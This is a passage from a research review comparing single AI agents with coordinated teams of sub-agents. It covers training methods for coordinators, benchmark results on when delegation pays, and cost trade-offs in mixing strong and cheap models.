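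These comparisons are between a trained swarm and a single agent, so they don't separate the effect of training from the effect of having sub-agents. Accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose during training, which suggests that the coordinator learned something useful. A stronger test would compare the trained coordinator with an untrained copy that has the same sub-agents.

According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Kimi K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. It also added a preview feature, Claw Groups, for coordinating agents from different vendors. Zhang treats the larger numbers as the product's publicly reported scale, which is little evidence of how Moonshot trained the newer model.

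### Learning from recorded examples

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the credit problem because it trains the coordinator to copy good choices. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) test it on a coordinator that can only delegate a subtask or give the final answer. For each subtask, the coordinator specifies an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model, much the same four things that Claude Code gives a sub-agent. Because it chooses these each time, it needs no predefined specialists.

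AOrchestra's best-known results involve no training. With Gemini 3 Flash as both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, it solved 80.0% of GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The best competing framework on the same model solved 66.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, AOrchestra scored 52.9% and the best competing framework scored 34.3%.

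A smaller experiment bears on Yan's advice to share full histories. On 50 GAIA tasks, sub-agents that received only an instruction solved 86%. Giving them the coordinator's entire context lowered this to 84%, while giving them only the context the coordinator selected raised it to 96%. The two-point drop is a single task and means little, but sub-agents with the selected context solved five more tasks than those with only an instruction. It therefore seems worthwhile for coordinators to learn what to leave out of a brief, too.

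For the training experiment, Ruan and colleagues replaced the coordinator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 recorded runs by Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning raised the coordinator's GAIA score from 57.0% to 68.5% and its average cost per task from $0.36 to $0.68. It also made 56% more attempts, so some of the improvement probably came from trying more often rather than writing better briefs. It still scored well below the Gemini 3 Flash coordinator, which was not fine-tuned and cost $0.79 per task.

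They also improved a coordinator by changing its prompt rather than its weights. Over five rounds, another model read records of the coordinator's runs and rewrote the prompt. When the coordinator could choose among several models for its sub-agents, this raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.2% and cut the cost per task from $0.70 to $0.57.

### Learning when not to delegate

Moonshot had to encourage its coordinator to delegate, while *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one to delegate selectively. At each turn, the coordinator either answers or writes a plan that assigns each subtask to a model and a type of action, such as running code or retrieving a document. It can send a simple question whole to one cheap model, or split a complex one into several subtasks, some of which run in parallel. The coordinator is a 7-billion-parameter model, and the workers are nine frozen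 commercial models whose prices differ more than a hundredfold.

The coordinator was first trained to imitate 61,201 successful runs by a stronger coordinator. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions that the stronger coordinator had failed to solve. A correct answer earned between 0.9 and 1.0 points, depending on its cost. A wrong answer earned at most 0.1, for a plan in the correct format. The coordinator therefore had a reason to prefer less expensive correct solutions, but it could not gain by sacrificing correctness to save money.

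The fully trained Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, at about 10 cents per question. The strongest rival, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% at $1.21 per question, though it scored slightly higher on GAIA (83.4% to 82.0%) and SWE-bench (82.4% to 81.8%). Uno-Orchestra's coordinator averaged 48.1% before training, 61.3% after imitation learning, and 74.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Two refinements, including separate credit for each turn, added the last 2.5 points.

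Much of the saving came from choosing the right worker, which is a different skill from dividing a task. During training, Cui and colleagues identified the workers to the coordinator only by anonymous labels, which they reshuffled in every run. When they used the workers' real names in one version, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. The coordinator had apparently learned to rely on brand names instead of testing which cheaper models were good enough.

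### Comparing one decision with another

Even with frozen sub-agents, a coordinator can plan well early in a run and badly later, and both plans receive the same final score. *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replaying parts of a run. Its coordinator proposes an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks and their dependencies, assigns the subtasks to frozen sub-agents, and uses the results to choose the next goal.

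During training, the program picks a milestone or plan partway through a run, keeps everything before it, and has the coordinator decide again. It then runs each alternative to the end. Because the alternatives share the same history, differences in their results reflect the decision more closely. Luck still affects the results, so a decision's score also depends on how many continuations support it. A decision with one success in one attempt scores about 0.83, while one with four successes in four attempts scores more than 0.99. A decision with no successes scores 0.5.

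Two further scores reward lower cost and valid, executable plans. Across seven benchmarks, E3-Orch beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points and got 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token, with tokens weighted by price. It ran 16.7% to 40.4% of its worker calls in parallel, while the rival systems ran none. Rival systems with a coordinator used the same base model for it and the same training settings as E3-Orch, so the comparison is fairer than most in this field.

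Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the branching comparisons, the average score fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the type of task. Without the cost score, performance fell by at most 1.7 points, but token use rose by 24% to 82%, apparently because training the coordinator only on correct answers does little to limit it.

Because the workers were frozen, Liu and colleagues could swap them without retraining the coordinator. Replacing the small workers used in training with GPT-5-mini raised the GAIA score from 20.5% to 45.7%. Swapping workers this way is a practical advantage of training only the coordinator, though the size of the increase also indicates how much the score depends on the workers.

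### Training both roles together

A frozen sub-agent can't adapt to its coordinator's instructions or learn which findings to report. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the coordinator and sub-agents together, using a single 4-billion-parameter model for all of them. Every agent in a run gets the same advantage, based on the final answer. The training averages over the agents in each run, so a coordinator can't increase its influence on the update just by starting more sub-agents.

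Their results on WideSearch separate the effect of adding sub-agents from the effect of training, which Moonshot's comparison combines. Working alone, the untrained model scored 20.1%. Giving it sub-agents raised this to 31.2%, and joint training raised it to 40.0%. A version trained to work alone reached 28.1%, less than the untrained team. When the number of sub-agents working at once rose to ten, the trained team kept improving, but the untrained team got worse, probably because its coordinator couldn't reconcile the sub-agents' conflicting reports.

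Xu and colleagues then tested the trained model in only one of the two roles. Using it only as the coordinator or only for the sub-agents gave similar gains in item F1, and using it in both roles worked best. Trained sub-agents helped more than a trained coordinator with completing whole table rows correctly. These results suggest that freezing the sub-agents misses a substantial improvement, at least with a small model. But Xu and colleagues also met the problems Moonshot wanted to avoid. They couldn't distinguish a bad plan from bad execution using a shared score, and letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents severely destabilised training.

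A main agent and its sub-agents can be trained jointly without sharing weights. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) describes a system in which they are separate models on separate servers. The sub-agents' server reads the main agent's rewards from a shared database and uses them to calculate the sub-agents' rewards.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and joint training in *From Delegation to Coordination*. They took one model that had already learned delegation by imitation, trained it in three ways on the same data, and tested each version on BrowseComp.

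| Training after imitation | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Sub-agent reports judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
| Coordinator only | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Both roles, with one shared score | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
| Both roles, with credit for each report | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

In the most successful version, another model labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. This model receives the correct answer and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not whether the team succeeded. Training then doesn't penalize a helpful report when the team fails or reinforce a harmful one when the team succeeds. Neutral reports receive the team's advantage as usual. This deals with the misleading report in the earlier example without freezing the agent that wrote it.

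The accuracy gain over imitation is only one percentage point, which could be chance on a benchmark of 1,266 questions. The 39.5% fall in critical steps is much harder to dismiss, especially since the reward didn't include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the coordinator from repeating searches, but they didn't measure this. Their coordinator-only version also lacked Moonshot's bonus for starting sub-agents, so its poor result is stronger evidence against simple frozen training than against Moonshot's full method.

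Training a team can also be unnecessary. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on mathematics and programming. In one arrangement, a coordinator writes a plan, three workers each propose a solution, and another agent writes the final answer. Joint training improved this team at every model size, but a team made of copies of one model trained to solve problems alone did as well or better.

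Only one of the three arrangements they tested, a generator paired with an evaluator, beat that simple alternative, and only when each role had its own trained weights. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. A model that trains alone has no chance to learn this exchange. In the coordinator arrangement, all three workers attempted the same problem, so there was little division of labour to learn. The results therefore apply less well to web research, where sub-agents look for different things.

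### Will training replace prompts?

In August 2025, before most of this work, the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that agents would learn to coordinate through training instead of relying on prompts. It pointed to Anthropic's research system, whose prompt fixed the agents' roles and specified how many to start. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", an instruction that users once added to get better reasoning and that later training made unnecessary. It expected the same here because AI companies would spend some of their growing computing power on training instances to work together, and because an agent that has seen a task can choose the number and type of sub-agents better than a programmer who hasn't.

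Epoch AI thought major laboratories might announce models trained this way within a year or two, and Moonshot did so in less than six months. It is less clear how far other companies have followed. Zhang found that, as of May 2026, public material on Codex and Claude Code described how their agents work together but didn't disclose whether they were trained to coordinate through reinforcement learning. OpenAI later said that its models judge well when to delegate, which is consistent with such training but doesn't confirm it.

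The experiments support the prediction most strongly for weaker models. Before training, the model that Wu and colleagues used scored 59.0% on BrowseComp alone and 58.0% with sub-agents, so delegation did not improve its score. After imitation and reinforcement learning, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with sub-agents. Nearly all of the improvement with sub-agents came from imitation, which raised the score to 72.5% before reinforcement learning began.

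Stronger models benefited from sub-agents without this training. In the same harness, sub-agents raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 67.4% to 75.3% and Qwen3.8-Max's from 63.2% to 72.3%, although Wu and colleagues had trained neither. The models' developers may have included delegation in the original training, or general ability may be enough. Similarly, AOrchestra's prompted Gemini 3 Flash coordinator did better than the small model trained to imitate it. A company with a strong model might therefore gain less from special coordination training than the small models did.

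Trained systems also still use prompts and fixed rules. E3-Orch uses hand-written prompts for its milestones and plans, Uno-Orchestra chooses from a fixed list of actions, and WideSeek-R1 allows only one layer of sub-agents. Within these limits, models now learn to make decisions such as how to divide a task and which worker to use. But among the 84 works and systems in his survey, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained a coordinator when to stop, a decision that Anthropic's early lead agent sometimes got wrong.

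Epoch AI also expected agents to learn to work in a shared environment, such as one codebase, without interfering with each other. The joint training described here mostly used search, mathematics and short programming problems, in which agents don't edit the same files. Teaching sub-agents to avoid the problem Yan described, where two of them make incompatible decisions at the same time, would require tasks in which one sub-agent's work can succeed by itself and still spoil another's.

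## Does delegation still pay as single agents get stronger?

The training that makes models better at delegating also makes them better at working alone. The hypothesis is that if they improve faster at working alone, delegation should become less useful with each generation, because a team can add less to what a single agent already does well.

Suppose a single agent solves a share *p* of its tasks. A team solves a share *g* of the tasks the single agent would have failed, but it also fails a share *h* of those the single agent would have solved, because of lost details or clashing decisions. The team's net gain is

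*g*(1 − *p*) − *h*·*p*.

If *g* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.1, the team gains 10 percentage points when the single agent scores 50%, breaks even at 75%, and loses 6 points at 90%. The gain shrinks as *p* rises if *g* and *h* stay the same. But a stronger model might also be a better coordinator, which would raise *g* and lower *h*. People may also give stronger models harder tasks, which would lower *p* again.

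### Fifty web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compares single agents and teams on 50 web applications. OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built every application from a written specification, both alone and as the coordinator of a team. Each model worked at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks as it works.

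A coordinator could run up to five sub-agents at once, and the sub-agents could not start their own. Both coordinators got the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each part, then integrate and verify the result. Other agents tested the finished applications by clicking through them in a browser, and each application's score is the share of tests it passed.

| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Change in points (95% interval) | Cost per application | Median time |
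|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 min |

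Only Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005). The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, mostly because each sub-agent rereads its own context at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's sub-agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, while Opus working alone read 55 million.

Only Sol saved time by using a team. Its coordinator divided the application among parallel sub-agents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually first wrote a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Such a contract can prevent the conflicting decisions Yan warned about, but working in waves loses much of the speed of parallel work.

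Someone using Sol at medium effort could spend extra money on a team or on more reasoning. The team adds 7.3 points for $1.85 per application, about 4 points per dollar. Maximum effort adds 11.4 points for $3.60, about 3 points per dollar, and takes three times as long. The team is therefore the better choice for someone in a hurry or with only $3 to spend, but maximum effort produces a better application. Adding a team on top of maximum effort adds only 1.4 points for another $3.72. Switching models may be the best option, since Opus alone at medium effort scored higher than every Sol setup and cost less than Sol alone at maximum effort.

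These results fit the hypothesis, since the weakest single agent gained the most. But the stronger agents may have gained less because they had fewer points left to gain. Sol at medium effort was 22.4 points short of a perfect score and Opus at maximum effort was 10.2 points short, and in both cases the team closed about a third of the gap. With scores this close to perfect, we can't tell whether teams have become less useful or the tasks have become too easy.

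Vals AI also ran each setup only once, so the intervals are wide. The interval for Opus at maximum effort includes the 7.3 points that Sol gained. All 50 tasks were of one kind, which Vals AI chose partly because it splits naturally into a database, an interface and other parts.

### A threshold at 45%

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general rule by testing nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. They ran each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

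One of the four teams was a hierarchy whose sub-agents could not message each other. The table lists the hierarchy's results in order of the single agent's average score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Hierarchy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
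| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One sub-agent can study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. Tasks in PlanCraft, where agents make objects in Minecraft, are not easy to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. The hierarchy assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, though only the third job was necessary. On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

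From all 260 results, Kim and colleagues estimated how the value of extra agents depends on the single agent's score. In their equation, adding agents changes the expected result in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236·*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt. Kim and colleagues checked this on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of 16 cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent.

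The threshold's position is uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 also loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from only six benchmarks. Scores are still significantly higher on tasks where the single agent does well, but this doesn't show that teams stop helping on those tasks.

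The structure of the task seems to matter more than the threshold. On three of the benchmarks, where single-agent scores are between 31% and 35%, the effect of a hierarchy ranges from −19% to +81%. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefit depends on whether a task can be divided.

### Testing the rule elsewhere

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service. Agents had to follow a company's written policy while serving a customer played by another model. Six models handled airline, retail and telecom cases, alone and as teams of three. In each team, a coordinator talked to the customer, one sub-agent used the database and another gave advice on policy. Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation.

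The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations, the single agent scored only 33% and 34%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

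But the teams had a serious handicap. The coordinator planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. Showing the coordinator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their results show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain from delegation, but they are poor evidence about well-built teams. The results also leave the main hypothesis open, because the estimated effect of capability on the gain could be strongly negative, zero or positive.

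Yang and Shi also describe how chance can make a team's benefit appear to shrink as the single agent's score rises. Suppose a single agent and a team both solve 45% of tasks in the long run. On a test of 20 tasks, the single agent might happen to solve 11 while the team solves the expected 9, so the team seems to hold back a strong agent. If the single agent happens to solve 7, the team seems to help a weak one. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks in each of the 16 cases that supported their rule. In Yang and Shi's simulation of such a test, the rule predicted the right direction 60% of the time even when capability had no effect, and 74% of the time when it had a substantial one.

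Models can also be too weak to benefit from delegation. According to *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to gain from additional agents. That can't be a fixed limit, since the 4-billion-parameter model in WideSeek-R1 gained from sub-agents even before training. Models from the same period can also differ in whether they benefit from dividing the work. *WybeCoder* (2026), which is about writing programs and proving them correct, finds that splitting the work into subgoals clearly helped Gemini 3, while a single agent working in sequence did better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

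*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the diminishing returns in earlier studies to agents reading too much of each other's output. The paper's own system, in which no agent assigns jobs, kept improving up to 128 agents. If that explanation is right, the apparent limit on teams comes partly from how particular systems were designed.

### The same budget for both

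A team can outperform a single agent partly because it uses more tokens, as Anthropic's research system probably did. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens. The agents worked only with text and answered questions that require combining several facts.

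Tran and Kiela expected the single agent to win because of the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the agents derive *M* entirely from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much information one thing contains about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that makes perfect use of *C* does at least as well as a team that has only *M*.

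Real agents don't always meet these conditions. They can overlook facts in a long context, so a good summary may be more useful to them than the full text. A sub-agent that searches the web also adds information that was never in the coordinator's context, so the inequality doesn't imply that a single agent should beat Anthropic's research system.

The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the parallel team, a planner divides the question into subtasks for different workers. In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.

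| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens leaves hardly any room to reason. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best arrangement or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela also compared successive Gemini models without a token limit. Both the single agent and a team that worked in sequence improved, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead, so there was no team advantage for stronger models to reduce.

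They then damaged the context by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30% of tokens replaced, but the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%. This supports one version of the hypothesis, in which models that make better use of long, messy contexts have less need to delegate.

Some teams beat single agents under matched conditions. *NeuroMAS* (2026) reports that a jointly trained team of small models beat a single agent with the same underlying model and number of trainable parameters. *MASTA* (2026) describes a specialised team that analyses security protocols with the program Tamarin. Running on Qwen 3.5-plus, the team outscored Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 when each system had one hour per protocol. It also beat a general coding agent that used the same Qwen model, so the team's design must have contributed. But the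 test covered only ten protocols, and a team can use far more tokens in an hour than a single agent.

### Three generations of one model

A more direct way to test the hypothesis is to follow one product as its model improves. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) did this with Codex's built-in sub-agents and three successive OpenAI models. The main tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a working copy it can run. Hidden tests then compare the agent's version with the original. The study used 30 randomly drawn tasks and a set of 16 hard ones.

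| Model | Random tasks, alone | Gain from sub-agents | Hard tasks, alone | Gain from sub-agents | Gain from one extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | +1.2 | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | +1.5 | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | +4.7 | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 |

On the hard tasks, the gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points to 2.8. Lyu and colleagues think this is because single agents used to stop too early. In all 17 runs they read of GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. When it rebuilt a database tool, for example, its own tests never connected to a database.

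Teams checked their work more, but a single agent could do the same if asked. The extra sentence in the table's last column told the agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this recovered most of the gain from sub-agents and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for a team. On the program atlas, the agent passed 47% of the tests alone, 75% with the extra sentence, and 77% with sub-agents. GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

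The evidence for a steady decline in the gain from sub-agents is still weak. On the hard tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored no higher alone than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it gained less from sub-agents, so a stronger single agent can't explain that part of the drop. On the random tasks, the gain didn't shrink, although more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7 points came from one program. Among the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Two runs of the same setup on the same task typically differed by about 7 points, so averages over so few tasks can shift by several points by chance.

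The cost of delegation was more consistent. On the random tasks, teams cost 2.6 to 3.2 times as much as single agents in all three generations, and they had no advantage at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues found a similar cost ratio with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, where a team cost 3.1 times as much as a single agent and raised the average on ten tasks from 90.7% to 95.5%.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger case for teams on the same benchmark. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on all 200 tasks, using the paper's own harness, teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. A coordinator that delegated only the planning, including the exploration of the original program, scored as high as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost.

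Samway and colleagues found the largest gains from delegation on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. Single agents stopping too early may explain part of the difference. Samway's single agents ran at medium reasoning effort and made only about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made between 44 and 140. If the single agents stopped too early even on easy tasks, a team's extra exploration would have helped there too.

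### Folding sub-agents into one agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to replace many of their sub-agents with skills for the main agent. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads only when a task calls for it. For example, a customer-service agent could load the rules for refunds when a customer asks for one. It would still have the whole conversation in its context, which a separate refund agent would lack.

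Anthropic compared designs at several companies and reports that a single agent with skills frequently beat both a team of sub-agents and a single all-purpose prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. One company had a dozen specialist sub-agents behind its customer-facing agent, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Others proposed systems with a classifier for the user's intent, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for recommendations and a coordinator on top. Anthropic usually responds that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data and firm checks on the output would cover most of the work. In Anthropic's experience, companies too often give every internal team its own sub-agent, so the system copies their organisation chart.

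Anthropic gives no scores for these comparisons, which come from its own customers, so it is hard to know how typical they are. But Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer goes against its short-term interest.

Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three cases:

- A single agent's work gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
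- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

Better models should make the first and third cases rarer, but they do less to remove the second, because even a very capable agent follows only one line of work at a time.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that a single agent with a library of skills can perform nearly as well as a team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. But the agent gets worse at choosing the right skill once the library passes a certain size, especially when the skills are similar. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps, but it also brings some of a team's structure back into the single agent.

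General agents have also overtaken hand-built systems in data analysis. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) compares a general coding agent with data agents that people designed for the task. Over successive models, the coding agent became more accurate than a specialised agent running on the same model, and came to use fewer tokens. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed about a quarter as many turns per task as with OpenAI's older o3. Like Anthropic's customer examples, this is mainly evidence against structure that people fix in advance, and weaker evidence against letting a model decide when to start a sub-agent.

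OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has long favoured a single agent. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (2024) discusses CodeR, a team in which a manager writes a plan and other agents reproduce a bug, locate it, fix it and verify the fix. Roles like these cause trouble when a problem doesn't match them. For example, the verifier can't search the code for the fault because only another agent has the tools to do so. Neubig also warned, as Yan later did, that details can get lost, and noted that several prompts are harder to maintain than one.

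Neubig proposed using one strong model with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. The prompt was the difficult part, because combining ten specialists' instructions costs more and can distract the model. One option was to retrieve only the instructions relevant to each task, which is close to what skills now do.

Neubig would still use several agents when one has access to privileged information, or when they act for different people. Stronger models don't remove either reason. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would still need separate contexts.

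### When the tasks grow too

Most of these comparisons keep the tasks fixed while the agents improve, but people will probably give better agents bigger jobs. ProgramBench already includes programs as complex as the video tool FFmpeg, and in 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is far too much work for one context window. Samway and colleagues argue that a single agent working longer eventually exhausts its context window, and that independent attempts repeat the work instead of dividing it.

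But a job can be too large for one context without requiring a team. A single agent can clear its context and continue, which on BrowseComp gave Kimi K2.5 most of the improvement that a swarm did. Lyu and colleagues tested this approach on three programs, with runs of up to 20 hours. After 8 to 12 hours, when a single agent's progress had slowed, they continued from its code in two ways, resuming the same conversation in one and starting a new session with an empty context every three hours in the other.

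The new sessions made faster progress than the resumed ones during the first hour in all six comparisons. In one comparison, the resumed agent spent that hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. The final scores were close in the other five. Lyu and colleagues also started a new team from the same code. The team improved the program sooner than the new single-agent sessions did, but the improvement was no larger for the same money.

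Teams that worked on a program from the beginning had a clear advantage over a single agent at equal cost on only one of the three programs, a tool called delta that displays differences between files. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone wrote all 7,728 lines of its version in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files. Lyu and colleagues think the better structure may have helped. On solar, a compiler, the team finished behind the single agent, partly because the coordinator added a check that rejected valid programs. The coordinator then ran 27 tests, but they missed the fault because they all used one-line programs, which the check accepted.

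Larger jobs also have more parts that can fail to fit together. In one long run, a team rebuilt the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The coordinator wrote the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two libraries depended on a part of the core that no agent built. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests needed the missing part.

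## Does the strongest model coordinate or do the work?

Most of the teams compared so far ran on a single model. Developers who mix models also have to decide which role to give the strongest one, which is usually the most expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig as saying that this became a practical question with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model more capable and more expensive than Claude Opus. In Breunig's view, developers started to think about "what work went where" because Fable cost so much and cheaper models could write so much of the code.

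Developers and researchers have tried four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Which model divides the task | Which model does most of the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinator | The strong model | A cheaper model | Claude Fable 5 directing Claude Sonnet 5 |
| One model throughout | The same model | The same model | GPT-5.5 in every role |
| Small coordinator | A small model trained for the role | Whichever model it picks, including stronger ones | An 8-billion-parameter model directing GPT-5 |
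| Adviser | The cheaper model, with advice from a strong one | The cheaper model | Sonnet 5 consulting Fable 5 |

A strong coordinator with cheap sub-agents can save a lot because sub-agents use most of the tokens. Suppose a team runs entirely on a strong model and its sub-agents use a share *w* of the tokens. A cheaper model costs 1/*k* as much per token but needs *t* times as many tokens for the same work. Moving the sub-agents to the cheaper model changes the team's cost to

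(1 − *w*) + *w*·*t*/*k*

times the original. If *w* is 0.9, *k* is 5 and *t* is 1, the team costs 28% as much as before. If the cheaper model needs twice as many tokens, it costs 46% as much, and if it needs five times as many, there is no saving. Making only the coordinator cheaper would save very little, since the team would still cost 92% of the original.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

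In the largest published test of different model mixes, Cursor had teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy or internet access. Cursor graded their programs on sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents it existed. Staff also read the code after each run to look for cheating.

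Cursor calls its coordinators planners and its sub-agents workers. A planner splits the goal into parts and can hand a part to another planner, so the tree grows deeper where the task is more complex. Planners never write code and workers never plan. Lin credits this separation more than parallel work. He believes that single agents drift on long jobs because they keep both the overall goal and the current detail in one context.

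Cursor tried four mixes of models in July 2026. After four hours they had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four eventually reached 100%. The total costs below come from Lin and from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Some of the costs for each role were calculated by subtraction.

| Planner | Workers | Planners' cost | Workers' cost | Total |
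|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | – | – | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | slightly under $928 | over $1,300 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |

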